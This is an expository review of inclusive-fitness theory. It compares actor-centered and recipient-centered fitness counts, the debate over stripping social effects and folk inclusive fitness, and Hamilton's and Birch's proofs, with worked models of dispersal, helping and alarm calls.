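Altruism is harder for selection to favor when relatives compete. An altruist reduces its own share by a fraction *C* and raises its partner's by a fraction *B*, so the effect on its inclusive fitness is *rB* − *C*. If its relatedness to the partner, *R*ᵢⱼ, is one-half and the partner's extra offspring displace unrelated individuals, the benefit must be more than twice the cost for altruism to be favored. If the offspring instead settle nearby and displace individuals whose relatedness to the altruist, *R*ᵢₖ, is one-quarter, *r* falls to 1/3 and the benefit must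 be more than three times the cost.

A modeler therefore has to know the life cycle first: when individuals are born, move, mate and die, and who competes with whom. The modeler then identifies when the behavior immediately affects the actor and recipient, and looks for every later point at which either of them competes for reproductive value. Compensation occurs at these later points, so the main danger is missing one.

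For populations with several classes, Scott and Wild multiply each deviation by the normal reproductive value of one member of the affected individual's class. For the juvenile helping its mother, this gives 2*b* − *c*, the same as the recipient-centered result, if the competitors are unrelated to the helper. Compensation happens within each class, so an extra son reduces the shares of other males.

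Scott and Wild don't prove that their procedure always gives the right stable trait value, and they recommend checking its result against a Taylor–Frank model of the same problem. A discrepancy means the modeler made a mistake in one of the two. When the answers match, the actor-centered version also explains why an individual would behave as it does.

### The forced helper and the termite queen

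In the 800 pairs, an altruist's help adds 4 offspring whatever its partner does, so it is clear which offspring to strip. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, argue that the definition breaks down when the effect of help depends on the recipient. Their main example is a version of Creel's paradox. In an imaginary species, animals can reproduce only in pairs, with one member breeding and the other helping. The breeder has 2 offspring. One member chooses its role, and its partner must take the other.

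If the chooser breeds, it wouldn't have had either offspring without its partner's help. Stripping removes both, and since the chooser helps nobody, its inclusive fitness is 0. If it helps instead, it has no offspring of its own but gets credit for 2*r* of its partner's. An organism that maximized inclusive fitness would therefore help. Yet with a relatedness of one-half, it would pass on twice as many genes by breeding.

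*Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* (Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues, 2024) argues that a measure of fitness should capture the causal properties of individuals. Wild and West discuss two of its cases against stripping. One is the queen of a higher termite, who can't reproduce without workers. Stripping removes all her offspring and leaves her with an inclusive fitness of 0, which would imply that selection should never favor becoming a queen.

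In the other case, Haldane is on a shore and can save only one of his two drowning children. He produced child A without help and child B with help from others. If stripping removes B from his inclusive fitness, he should save A. This is absurd, because the help he received makes no difference to how many of his genes each child carries.

Fromhage and Jennions describe three possible responses. One is to strip literally, as in these examples, and conclude that inclusive fitness isn't what organisms appear to maximize. Another, which they attribute to Grafen and Martin Nowak, is to hold that inclusive fitness is undefined when effects aren't additive. The third is to calculate only the effect of a particular gene or trait, rather than a total for the whole organism. They regard this as a good way to predict whether a gene will spread, but it leaves open what an organism as a whole is adapted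 to achieve.

### Folk inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions propose counting all of an organism's offspring, without stripping out those due to its social environment. If an organism has *X* offspring and causes relatives of relatedness *r* to have *Y* more, its "folk inclusive fitness" is *X* + *rY*. They chose the name because many textbooks already define inclusive fitness this way, against the advice of theorists. Under this definition, a breeder in the forced pair scores 2 and a helper scores 2*r*, so breeding is better. The termite queen's offspring count toward her fitness, and Haldane has no reason to prefer either child.

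Their justification begins with conflicts inside the genome. A gene can spread by getting into more than half of its carrier's sperm, even if it lowers the sperm count and so harms the carrier's other genes. Mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress it will then spread. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members unite against anyone who harms the rest.

Fromhage and Jennions represent the majority with an imagined "reference gene" that is rare, follows the normal rules of inheritance and hardly ever affects its carrier. An organism's folk inclusive fitness is proportional to the number of copies of this gene that exist because of that organism. They argue that selection across the whole genome will, in the long run, produce organisms that act as if to maximize this number. They predict that organisms tend to have traits that give them higher folk inclusive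 fitness, in their actual social environment, than the available alternatives would. They don't claim that average folk inclusive fitness rises over time.

Folk inclusive fitness is the unstripped count, which for the 800 pairs is 9 for altruists and 6 for non-altruists. Fromhage and Jennions accept that comparing these scores overstates the benefit of helping. They instead compare an individual's score with the score it would have if it alone behaved differently.

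An altruist whose partner is also an altruist has 8 offspring and gets credit for 2 of its partner's, for a score of 10. If it stopped helping while its partner kept helping, it would have 9 offspring and no credit, for a score of 9. If an altruist with an unhelpful partner stopped helping, its score would fall from 6 to 5. The difference of 1 in both cases is the inclusive-fitness effect of helping, *rb* − *c*. Help received from the partner does not affect the difference because it is the same whether or not the altruist helps. At a cost of 2.5, an altruist would gain 0.5 by stopping, so this comparison has the right sign even though the gap between the two types does not.

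Many genes can't change one individual's behavior alone, because relatives with the same gene behave the same way. Fromhage and Jennions call this the mirror effect and illustrate its consequences with two siblings. If only one helps, it has 1 fewer offspring and its sibling has 10 more, but if both help, they get in each other's way and neither benefits. A gene that always makes its carriers help can't spread, because only siblings without the gene ever benefit from it.

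In a population where nobody helps, however, a single helper would raise its folk inclusive fitness by 10/2 − 1 = 4. A gene for helping only a younger sibling would produce this gain without the interference and would spread. Fromhage and Jennions conclude that the population stays without helpers only if such mutations never arise. The example is a reply to earlier models that excluded these mutations, and it doesn't describe any known animal.

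David Queller, who had refereed the paper, published a commentary on the proposal in the same journal, *What life is for* (2019). Wild and West cite it when they call the proposal a serious and unresolved challenge. Queller had solved the forced-helper problem in 1996 without assigning an inclusive fitness to the organism. He imagined two genes, one active only in the breeder and the other only in the helper, and applied Hamilton's rule to each. Like the folk measure, this method predicts that the chooser will breed.

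### Stripping only the deviations

Wild and West argue that the paradoxes come from stripping too much. On their account, one removes only what is peculiar to an individual's own surroundings, meaning the effects of its neighbors' departures from average behavior. Effects that everyone experiences stay in the baseline, just as everyone gets wet when it rains. Their formula is

*W*_IF = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁*r*)Δ*z*

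Here w̄ is the population's mean fitness and Δ*z* is the amount by which the individual's trait exceeds the population average. The coefficient β₀ is the effect of a unit of the trait on the individual's own offspring, and β₁ is its effect on the partner's offspring.

In the forced pair, let the trait be the chooser's probability of helping, which averages z̄. An average chooser has 2(1 − z̄) offspring, and these still count even though they depended on help. A chooser whose probability of helping is Δ*z* above average has 2Δ*z* fewer offspring and gives its partner 2Δ*z* more. The inclusive fitness effect is (−2 + 2*r*)Δ*z*, which is negative for any increase in helping unless the partners are clones, so the chooser should breed.

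If Haldane saves child A more often than the average parent does, he loses child B more often by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so he has no reason to prefer either child.

For the termites, Wild and West ask what happens if a queen and a worker exchange roles. If a helped queen has *f* offspring, the exchange changes her inclusive fitness by −*f* + *rf* and the worker's by *f* − *rf*, so being the queen is better unless the two are clones. In a colony with *N* workers, Wild and West estimate the queen's inclusive fitness at about *N* times a worker's, and some mature colonies have more than a million workers. This is a rough extrapolation from a model of two individuals, but it correctly ranks the queen above the worker, whereas stripping all of the queen's offspring from her fitness reverses the ranking.

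Dispersal is a more realistic test of which effects to strip from an individual's fitness. In Wild and West's version, each offspring has its own tendency to leave home. On average, a fraction *z* of offspring leave, and a fraction *μ* of those die on the way. An offspring that survives to compete for a breeding place has an expected success of 1/(1 − *μz*).

Now suppose one offspring becomes slightly more likely to leave. The risk of dying lowers its own expected success at a rate of *μ*/(1 − *μz*). By leaving, it also makes room at home, and a share (1 − *z*)/(1 − *μz*) of the benefit goes to competitors that were born there. Only these are its relatives. The inclusive-fitness effect is

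[1/(1 − *μz*)] × [−*μ* + *r*(1 − *z*)/(1 − *μz*)] Δ*z*

Setting this to zero gives *z* = (*r* − *μ*)/(*r* − *μ*²), the same formula that Taylor and Frank derived from the recipient's side.

The factor 1 − *μz* appears throughout because everyone else's normal dispersal determines how much competition there is. This is a social effect, but the calculation would be impossible without it. Only the unusual dispersal of the actor's relatives, who tend to have the same gene, has to be removed. Including it, as the raw folk count does, would double the calculated benefit to relatives. With one mother per patch and half of the dispersers dying, the predicted dispersal rate would then rise from 67 percent to about 86 percent.

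Hamilton's wording gives Fromhage and Jennions some support, because he described the fitness an individual would have "if not exposed to any of the harms or benefits" of its social environment. But models of dispersal and sex allocation have kept ordinary competition in the baseline for decades, which supports Wild and West.

The narrower reading also predates their reply. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, define the baseline as excluding a social interaction only if there is genetic variation in who performs it. If all termite workers help and there is no genetic variation in helping, nothing is subtracted from the queen's fitness.

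Wild and West's baseline differs from Hamilton's in the 800 pairs because half of the organisms help. Mean fitness is 6.5, and the effect of altruism is −1 + 4 × 1/2 = 1 per unit. Altruists help half a unit more than average and non-altruists half a unit less, so they score 7 and 6 respectively.

| Measure | Altruist | Non-altruist | Gap when *c* = 1 | Gap when *c* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness, all social effects stripped | 6 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
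| Inclusive fitness, only deviations stripped | 7 | 6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Folk inclusive fitness | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Both forms of stripping give the true gap at either cost. Wild and West's version has another advantage: its scores average 6.5, the population's real mean fitness, so that average can be used as the divisor in the Price equation. The average of scores of 6 and 5 can't be used this way. Each type's score in their version also equals its average number of offspring, but an individual's score can differ from its own number of offspring, since an altruist scores 7 whether it has 8 offspring or 4.

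### The remaining disagreement

Wild and West consider the folk measure useless in practice. They argue that it counts some benefits twice, and that comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise cancels the error and gives the ordinary inclusive-fitness effect. They add that nobody has shown this works in every case. Fromhage and Jennions don't expect the two approaches to match when effects interact, and see this as the folk measure's advantage.

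The two sides also disagree about whether double counting matters for genes that rarely affect their carriers. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers help one time in a hundred, with the same costs and benefits as in the original 800 pairs and a relatedness of one-half. An individual that helps has a net gain of 1, including the credit for its help. Its partner has a 1 in 200 chance of helping too, which adds only 0.02 on average. Fromhage and Jennions are making this comparison when they call double counting negligible.

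Most carriers do nothing, so the average cost across all carriers is only 0.01 and the average credit for giving help is 0.02. But carriers also receive 0.02 from one another. Including that help gives a total of 0.03 instead of the correct 0.01, an error proportionally as large as the one in the 800 pairs. Wild and West are therefore right that rare expression doesn't make it safe to compare carriers with non-carriers, though comparing helping with not helping in a single individual is still sound.

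They also dispute the claim that the folk approach does not need to assume weak selection. They found that Garcia-Costoya and Fromhage's 2021 folk analysis uses a single population average to describe different groups. In their view, only weak selection justifies this step.

It is harder to say whether an organism has a single total. *X* + *rY* covers all of its traits. Wild and West say that inclusive fitness does too, but their formula measures one trait at a time, and the effects it removes depend on the trait. For a gene that affects dispersal, it removes the effects of relatives' unusual dispersal, and for a gene that affects sex ratios, those of relatives' unusual sex ratios. Fromhage and Jennions had objected in 2019 that such procedures give no overall figure for the organism. Some theorists don't look for one. According to Birch, Queller treats inclusive fitness as a property of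 a trait or strategy, and Akçay and Van Cleve treat it as a property of a lineage.

The folk measure does give a total, but the total includes offspring an organism has because of its neighbors' behavior. Wild and West object that an organism can't appear designed to maximize something it doesn't control. Fromhage and Jennions reply that in nature no part of an organism's reproduction is beyond its influence. Even a termite queen with a million workers has to put resources into her own ovaries to turn their help into offspring.

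## Why the two counts agree

Hamilton claimed in 1964 that either measure would give the direction of selection, but he didn't prove it. He gave an argument in 1970, in a paper on selfishness and spite that drew on Price's equation. Birch reconstructs the argument and finds two unstated assumptions in it. The argument concerns inclusive fitness as Hamilton first defined it, with all social effects stripped out.

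Both counts can start from the same table. For a population of *N* individuals, the entry in row *i* and column *j*, *s*ᵢⱼ, is the effect of individual *j*'s behavior on individual *i*'s number of offspring. Birch interprets this effect causally, as roughly how much *i*'s number of offspring would have differed if *i* had never interacted with *j*. Each row lists the effects on one recipient, and each column the effects of one actor. The diagonal holds each individual's effect on itself, such as the reduction in its own offspring from helping others.

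This part of the table covers two of the 800 pairs. Individuals 1 and 2 are altruists paired with each other. Individual 3 is an altruist whose partner, individual 4, is not.

| Recipient | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Column total, weighted by relatedness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

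The column totals count each effect on a partner at one-half and each effect on oneself in full. Adding the baseline of 5 to the row and column totals gives the numbers of offspring and the inclusive fitnesses found earlier.

### The proof

The proof has to show that row totals and weighted column totals have the same covariance with genotype. It begins by writing an individual's actual number of offspring as

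*w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the baseline, the sum runs along row *i*, and *e*ᵢ is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. Neighbor-modulated fitness is *a*ᵢ + Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, without the leftover. Additivity comes in at this line. It is the condition that the leftovers are either zero or make no difference to the change in gene frequency. Birch calls the structure of interactions strongly additive if every leftover is zero, and weakly additive if some are not but they have no effect on gene frequencies. The proof needs only the weak form, which is harder to check in nature, because one would have to know whether the leftovers are associated with any genes.

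The inclusive fitness of individual *j* is *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *r*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ, where the sum runs down column *j* and *r*ᵢⱼ is the relatedness between actor *j* and recipient *i*. The baselines are the same in both measures and so have the same covariance with genotype, which leaves only the social effects to compare.

Let *p*ᵢ be the frequency of the gene within individual *i*, and p̄ the average in the population. The covariance between row totals and genotype is

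Cov(Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*p*ᵢ − p̄)*s*ᵢⱼ

This multiplies every entry in the table by the amount by which its recipient's genotype differs from the average, then adds up the results. Because relatedness is a regression slope, one can replace the recipient's deviation with a prediction from the actor's deviation, plus an error:

*p*ᵢ − p̄ = *r*ᵢⱼ(*p*ⱼ − p̄) + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Putting this into the double sum gives

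(1/*N*) Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − p̄) Σᵢ *r*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ + (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *ε*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ

Actor's control is the assumption that the term with the errors is zero. In words, a recipient's genotype predicts the social effects it receives only through its correlation with the actors' genotypes, and not in some other way, such as by making the recipient better at using help. What remains is the covariance between weighted column totals and the actors' genotypes, so

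Cov(Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢ) = Cov(Σᵢ *r*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

In the full 800 pairs, the gene has a frequency of one-half, so an altruist's genotype is 1/2 above average and a non-altruist's is 1/2 below. The table contains 800 entries of 4, one for each altruist's help, of which 600 fall on altruists and 200 on non-altruists. Counting by recipient gives 4 × (600 × 1/2 − 200 × 1/2) = 800. Counting by actor gives 800 × 2 × 1/2 = 800, because all 800 entries come from altruists and each counts as 2 after weighting. The costs lie on the diagonal, where actor and recipient are the same individual, and contribute −400 to either count. The total is therefore 400, and dividing by 1,600 individuals gives the covariance of 1/4 found earlier.

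The errors are large for individual pairs. The regression line predicts that an altruist's partner will be 1/4 above average, but 600 of the partners are 1/4 above that prediction and 200 are 3/4 below it. These errors cancel because every partner gains the same number of offspring, 4. They would not cancel if altruists gained more than 4 from the same help.

Additivity connects the table to the offspring that individuals actually have, so if it fails, both measures as Hamilton defined them have a problem. Actor's control connects the rows to the columns, and without it the column totals can be wrong even when the row totals are right. Birch notes that Alan Grafen's more general 2006 proof, which allows for uncertainty and different social roles, makes the same two assumptions but states them explicitly.

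### One relatedness, two formulas

Taylor and colleagues prove that the two counts agree for traits that vary by degree. They write an individual's fitness *W* as a function of the phenotypes *P*ₖ of everyone who affects it. If the phenotypes differ only slightly from the normal one, fitness is approximately a sum of separate effects, and each derivative ∂*W*/∂*P*ₖ takes the place of an entry in Hamilton's table. If fitness is already linear in the phenotypes, the equations hold for large effects too.

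In this proof the two counts appear to use different measures of relatedness. The recipient-centered count uses

cov(*G*, *P*ₖ) / cov(*G*, *P*)

where *G* is the genotype of the recipient under study and *P*ₖ the phenotype of the *k*th actor that affects it. The actor-centered count uses

cov(*G*ₖ, *P*) / cov(*G*, *P*)

where *P* is now the phenotype of the actor under study and *G*ₖ the genotype of the *k*th recipient. Different researchers introduced these formulas, in 1978 and 1980, and biologists have often compared their merits.

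The two formulas have the same value because each compares a recipient's genotype with an actor's phenotype over the same set of interactions. Suppose older sisters feed younger ones. One modeler picks a younger sister at random and asks whether her genotype predicts how much her older sister feeds her. Another picks an older sister and asks whether the amount she feeds predicts the younger one's genotype. Both are computing the covariance between the younger sister's genotype and the older sister's behavior over the same pairs. Taylor and colleagues therefore write both formulas as cov(*G*_R, *P*_A)/cov(*G*, *P*), where R is the recipient and A is the actor. In both, the denominator is the covariance between genotype and phenotype among the actors.

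In the 800 pairs, let *P* be 1 for an individual that helps and 0 for one that doesn't. In 600 of the 1,600 combinations of actor and recipient, the actor helps and the recipient has the gene. The numerator is 600/1,600 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 and the denominator is 1/4, so relatedness is 1/2 by either formula.

Modelers usually assume weak selection again when they calculate relatedness from ancestry. Selection changes which lineages survive, so probabilities of common descent are exact only for genes that do not affect fitness. They are a good approximation when the effects are small.

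Birch's 2013 dissertation, *Kin Selection*, gives another proof that does not assume weak selection and allows genes to pass unfairly to offspring. It starts from Frank's multivariate method. The recipient-centered version multiplies each effect on fitness by how well a recipient's genotype predicts the behavior around it and how faithfully the recipient passes on its genes. The actor-centered version multiplies the effect by how well an actor's genotype predicts its own behavior and how well that genotype predicts the genes of the recipient's offspring.

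Birch assumes that genetic similarity between actor and recipient is the only source of the correlations between them. A recipient's genotype then predicts its neighbors' behavior only because it predicts their genotypes, which in turn predict what they do. Likewise, an actor's genotype predicts the genes of the recipient's offspring only because it predicts the recipient's own genes, which the recipient passes on. Either way, the weight on an effect becomes

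relatedness × (actor's genotype → actor's behavior) × (recipient's genes → offspring's genes)

The proof also assumes that transmission is equally faithful in every class of recipient and that genetic variation is equal in every class of actor. Under these assumptions, the two totals always have the same sign. Birch expects the assumption about genetic similarity to hold in many populations where relatives meet because they don't move far or because they recognize one another, since both mechanisms bring genetically similar individuals together.

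### Helping on a crowded patch

Taylor and colleagues also compare the two counts in a model where relatives compete for space.

Each patch of habitat has *n* breeding places, each occupied by an asexual individual with one set of genes and many offspring. Before they disperse, the offspring meet in random pairs. An offspring that helps loses *c* and its partner gains *b*, both small fractions of normal fitness. A fraction *d* of the offspring, called the dispersal rate, then leave for distant patches, and an equal number of immigrants arrive. Everyone on the patch then competes for the *n* places. Because the number of places is fixed, the *b* − *c* extra offspring from each act of helping must displace others.

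The actor-centered count follows a single act of helping. Let *R* be the relatedness between two random offspring born on the same patch. The helper's loss counts as −*c* and the partner's gain as *bR*. An extra offspring stays on the patch with probability 1 − *d* and competes there with the offspring left after dispersal. Of these, a fraction 1 − *d* were born on the patch, and the rest are unrelated immigrants. An extra offspring that leaves competes only with nonrelatives. The average relatedness of the helper to a displaced individual is therefore (1 − *d*)²*R*, and the total is

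−*c* + *bR* − (*b* − *c*)(1 − *d*)²*R*

The recipient-centered count begins with a fitness function. Let *P*₀ be an individual's own probability of helping and *P*₁ that of a random offspring born on the same patch. Before competition, the individual's expected success is 1 − *cP*₀ + *bP*₁. If it leaves, it meets normal competition. If it stays, helping on its home patch has raised the number of competitors by a factor of 1 + *P*₁(*b* − *c*)(1 − *d*). Its fitness is therefore

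*W* = *d*(1 − *cP*₀ + *bP*₁) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *cP*₀ + *bP*₁) / [1 + *P*₁(*b* − *c*)(1 − *d*)]

For small *b* and *c* this is approximately

*W* = 1 − *cP*₀ + *bP*₁ − (*b* − *c*)(1 − *d*)²*P*₁

Differentiating and weighting the effect of *P*₁ by *R* gives the same total as before.

The factor (1 − *d*)² has a different meaning in each count. In the actor-centered count, it is part of the relatedness, because it measures how likely the displaced individual is to be a native of the helper's patch. In the recipient-centered count, it is part of the effect on fitness, because an individual suffers from crowding only if it stays home, and only from the extra competitors that also stayed. Relatedness in this count is the full *R*.

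Whether selection favors helping depends on *R*, which itself depends on dispersal. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculates it by choosing two offspring born on the same patch. With probability 1/*n* they have the same mother and a relatedness of 1. Otherwise their mothers were both born on the patch with probability (1 − *d*)², and in that case the mothers' relatedness was also *R*. This gives

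*R* = 1/*n* + [(*n* − 1)/*n*](1 − *d*)²*R*

and hence

*R* = 1 / [*n* − (*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)²]

which is the formula Frank used for strands of genetic material in a cell, with immigration in place of dispersal.

Collecting the terms in *b* and *c*, helping spreads when

*bR*[1 − (1 − *d*)²] > *c*[1 − (1 − *d*)²*R*]

Rearranging the equation for *R* shows that the bracket on the right equals *nR*[1 − (1 − *d*)²]. As long as some offspring disperse, the common factor cancels and leaves *b* > *nc*, which does not depend on the dispersal rate.

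With two breeders per patch and half the offspring dispersing, (1 − *d*)² is 1/4 and *R* is 1/(2 − 1/4) = 4/7. The total is −*c* + 4*b*/7 − (*b* − *c*)/7, or (3*b* − 6*c*)/7, which is positive only if *b* is more than 2*c*. Other dispersal rates give the same threshold.

| Dispersal rate, *d* | Relatedness, *R* | Weight on competition, (1 − *d*)²*R* | Total effect of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50*b* − *c* |
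| 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.43*b* − 0.86*c* |
| 1/10 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16*b* − 0.32*c* |

When everyone disperses, the only relatives an offspring meets are its siblings, who make up half of the patch. When few disperse, the mothers are usually related as well, so the partner is a closer relative, but so are the individuals its extra offspring displace. These changes offset each other exactly, though the total shrinks and selection becomes weaker. If nobody disperses, the patch eventually contains only one genotype, and helping makes no difference. A calculation that left out competition would be badly wrong at low dispersal. At *d* = 1/10, it would put the required benefit at only 1.19 times the cost.

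Taylor's paper mainly concerns helping between breeders, where *b* is a total benefit divided equally among the *n* breeders on the patch, including the helper. The condition is again *b* > *nc*, but now means that the helper's own share, *b*/*n*, must exceed its cost, *c*. Selection therefore never favors a net sacrifice, however closely related the neighbors are. Taylor notes that the same threshold does permit altruism when the offspring help each other just before dispersal. If each breeder has *k* offspring, a helper's own share is only *b*/(*kn*), which can be much smaller than its cost.

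The exact cancellation also depends on each offspring having the same chance of leaving. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, confirm that the threshold remains *n* times the cost if some dispersers die on the way. When offspring can respond to crowding, however, selection favors a rule under which every patch keeps the same number of offspring and any surplus leaves, so the extra offspring created by helping no longer displace relatives at home. With two breeders per patch and half of the dispersers dying, their formulas give a threshold of about 1.73 times the cost instead of 2. In simulations of populations with 50,000 breeders, altruism evolved more easily when there was less dispersal, as predicted.

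### Juveniles that help adults

The two counts gave the same expression in the patch model, but they can give totals of different sizes when actors and recipients belong to different classes, as in Taylor and colleagues' model of juveniles that help adults.

Each adult produces 10 juveniles a year and has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving. A juvenile has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming an adult the next year and otherwise dies. The population is stable with 10 juveniles for every adult, and an adult's reproductive value is 20 times a juvenile's. A juvenile can lower its own fitness by a fraction *c* to raise a neighboring adult's fitness by a fraction *b*. Let *R* be their relatedness, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the reproductive values of a juvenile and an adult.

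The actor-centered count takes a single juvenile. It loses *v*₁*c*, and the adult it helps gains *v*₂*b*, so the total is

−*v*₁*c* + *v*₂*bR*

The recipient-centered count needs a fitness function for each class. A juvenile's fitness depends only on its own behavior, while an adult's depends on an average of 10 juveniles that may help it. The count then weights each class by its frequency, which is 10 for juveniles and 1 for adults:

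10(−*v*₁*c*) + 1(10*v*₂*bR*) = 10(−*v*₁*c* + *v*₂*bR*)

The 10 multiplying the cost comes from the number of juveniles, and the 10 multiplying the benefit comes from the number of helpers per adult. The two numbers must match because each act of helping involves one helper and one adult. The recipient-centered total therefore covers 10 acts of helping, while the actor-centered total covers one.

Suppose *R* is one-half, and a juvenile gives up 5 percent of its fitness to raise an adult's by 1 percent. In units of a juvenile's reproductive value, the actor-centered total is −0.05 + 20 × 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.05, and the recipient-centered total is 0.5. Both totals are positive, so helping spreads, and both change sign when *c* reaches 10*b*.

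The ratio depends on the units for class frequencies. If the frequencies were fractions of the whole population, 10/11 and 1/11, the recipient-centered total would be 10/11 of the actor-centered one. More generally, if each actor affects *n*ⱼ members of class *j*, the number of actors affecting each member is *n*ⱼ times the ratio of actors to members of that class. Multiplying this number by the class's frequency leaves the actors' frequency as a factor in every term. This factor is always positive, so it can't change the direction of selection.

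A modeler still has to do the conversion correctly. *Transmission of social status drives cooperation and offspring philopatry* (2023) models helping between high-status and low-status breeders. It uses separate symbols for the effect of a class of actors on one recipient and the effect of one actor on a class of recipients. Using one in place of the other would have made the benefit in the juvenile model wrong by a factor of 10.

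### What agreement means

The two counts agree on the direction of selection. Where Hamilton's proof applies, they also agree on the covariance between fitness and genotype. An individual can still score differently in the two counts, as both members of a mixed pair do.

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, warn that biologists can't use the two measures interchangeably, although the technical literature often treats them as synonyms. They cite mathematical papers that discuss whether organisms maximize inclusive fitness but calculate neighbor-modulated fitness. In those models, the averages of the two measures are equal only because the new gene's frequency stays at zero. Once the gene is common enough for its carriers' help to affect the whole population, Hamilton's diluting effect makes the averages differ.

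Varying the frequency of altruists, p̄, in the paired population shows this. If relatedness stays at one-half and the costs and benefits stay the same, an altruist has an altruistic partner with probability (1 + p̄)/2 and a non-altruist has one with probability p̄/2. Altruists therefore average 6 + 2p̄ offspring and non-altruists average 5 + 2p̄. Their inclusive fitnesses are 6 and 5, respectively, at every frequency.

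| Frequency of altruists | Mean offspring, altruist and non-altruist | Inclusive fitness, altruist and non-altruist | Population mean, offspring | Population mean, inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 7 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Close to 1 | 8 and 7 | 6 and 5 | 8 | 6 |

Altruists lead by 1 in every row, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. Over that time the average organism gains 3 offspring, while its inclusive fitness rises by only 1.

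## Where the two counts part

The altruists' lead was the same in both counts because each act of help added 4 offspring, whoever received it. Birch describes an exception. An animal that gives an alarm call warns its neighbors about a predator but also reveals its own position, so it benefits less when a neighbor calls. The value of a call therefore depends on whether the recipient also calls, and so on the recipient's genes. This violates actor's control, one of the two conditions in the proof.

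Suppose the altruists in the 800 pairs are callers and the rest are silent. Calling still reduces the caller's offspring by 1. A partner's call still gives a silent animal 4 more offspring, but it gives a caller only 2 more.

| Individual | Partner | Number of individuals | Offspring each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Caller | 600 | 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Caller | Silent | 200 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Silent | Caller | 200 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
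| Silent | Silent | 600 | 5 |

Callers average 5.5 offspring and silent animals average 6. Selection therefore opposes calling, and the gene's frequency falls from 50 percent to about 47.8 percent.

The actor-centered count, by contrast, wrongly predicts that calling will spread. Three-quarters of callers have a calling partner, which gains 2 offspring from the call, and the rest have a silent partner, which gains 4. A call adds 2.5 offspring on average, or 1.25 after multiplying by a relatedness of one-half. Callers therefore score 5 − 1 + 1.25 = 5.25, while silent animals score 5.

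The mistake comes from using one relatedness for all partners when the partners without the gene gain twice as much as those with it. In the table of effects behind the proof, callers now receive 600 entries of 2 and silent animals receive 200 entries of 4. Counting by recipient gives 600 × 2 × 1/2 − 200 × 4 × 1/2 = 200, while counting by actor gives 800 × 1.25 × 1/2 = 500. After subtracting 400 for the costs, the total is −200 by recipient and 100 by actor. The difference of 300 is the sum of the prediction errors, which canceled out when every partner gained the same amount.

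### The regression repair

A statistical adjustment can correct the actor-centered count. Let *y* be 1 if an animal calls and 0 if it is silent, and let *z* be the same for its partner. Its number of offspring is

*W* = 5 − *y* + 4*z* − 2*yz*

The last term applies only when both animals call. This is synergy, written *d*, and here *d* = −2. (Written this way, every call has a fixed benefit of 4, and the condition that fails is additivity instead of actor's control. The offspring numbers are the same.)

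Regression replaces this formula with the closest one in which the effects of *y* and *z* add together. It approximates *yz* by a constant plus *k*(*y* + *z*), with the same *k* for both animals because their positions are interchangeable. The effect of calling is then −*c* + *kd* on the caller and *b* + *kd* on its partner.

The least-squares value of *k* satisfies

Cov(*yz*, *y*) = *k*[Var(*y*) + Cov(*y*, *z*)]

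If p̄ is the gene's frequency, a caller's partner also calls with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)p̄. The left side is therefore p̄(1 − p̄)[*r* + (1 − *r*)p̄], and the right side is *k*p̄(1 − p̄)(1 + *r*). Dividing gives

*k* = [*r* + (1 − *r*)p̄] / (1 + *r*)

When half the animals are callers, *k* is 1/2. The effect on the caller is −1 − 1 = −2 and the effect on the partner is 4 − 1 = 3. Weighting the second by relatedness gives −2 + 3/2 = −0.5, the correct gap between callers and silent animals.

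The adjusted formula is slightly wrong for every individual. It predicts 6.25 offspring for a caller with a calling partner, when the actual number is 6, and 3.25 for a caller with a silent partner, when the actual number is 4. But the errors average to zero among callers and, separately, among silent animals, so they don't affect the predicted change in the gene's frequency.

The drawback of the repair is that the credited effects, −2 on the caller and 3 on its partner, no longer describe what any animal causes. If its partner is silent, an animal loses 1 offspring by calling and adds 4 to its partner's output. If its partner calls, it loses 3, because it also gets less from the partner's call, and adds 2 to its partner's output.

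The credited effects also change with the gene's frequency, even if relatedness and the payoffs stay the same.

| Frequency of callers | *k* | Credited effect on caller | Credited effect on partner | Callers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1/3 | −1.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Close to 1 | 2/3 | −2.33 | 2.67 | −1 |

An animal with a silent partner would thus get less credit for the same call as calling became more common elsewhere in the population.

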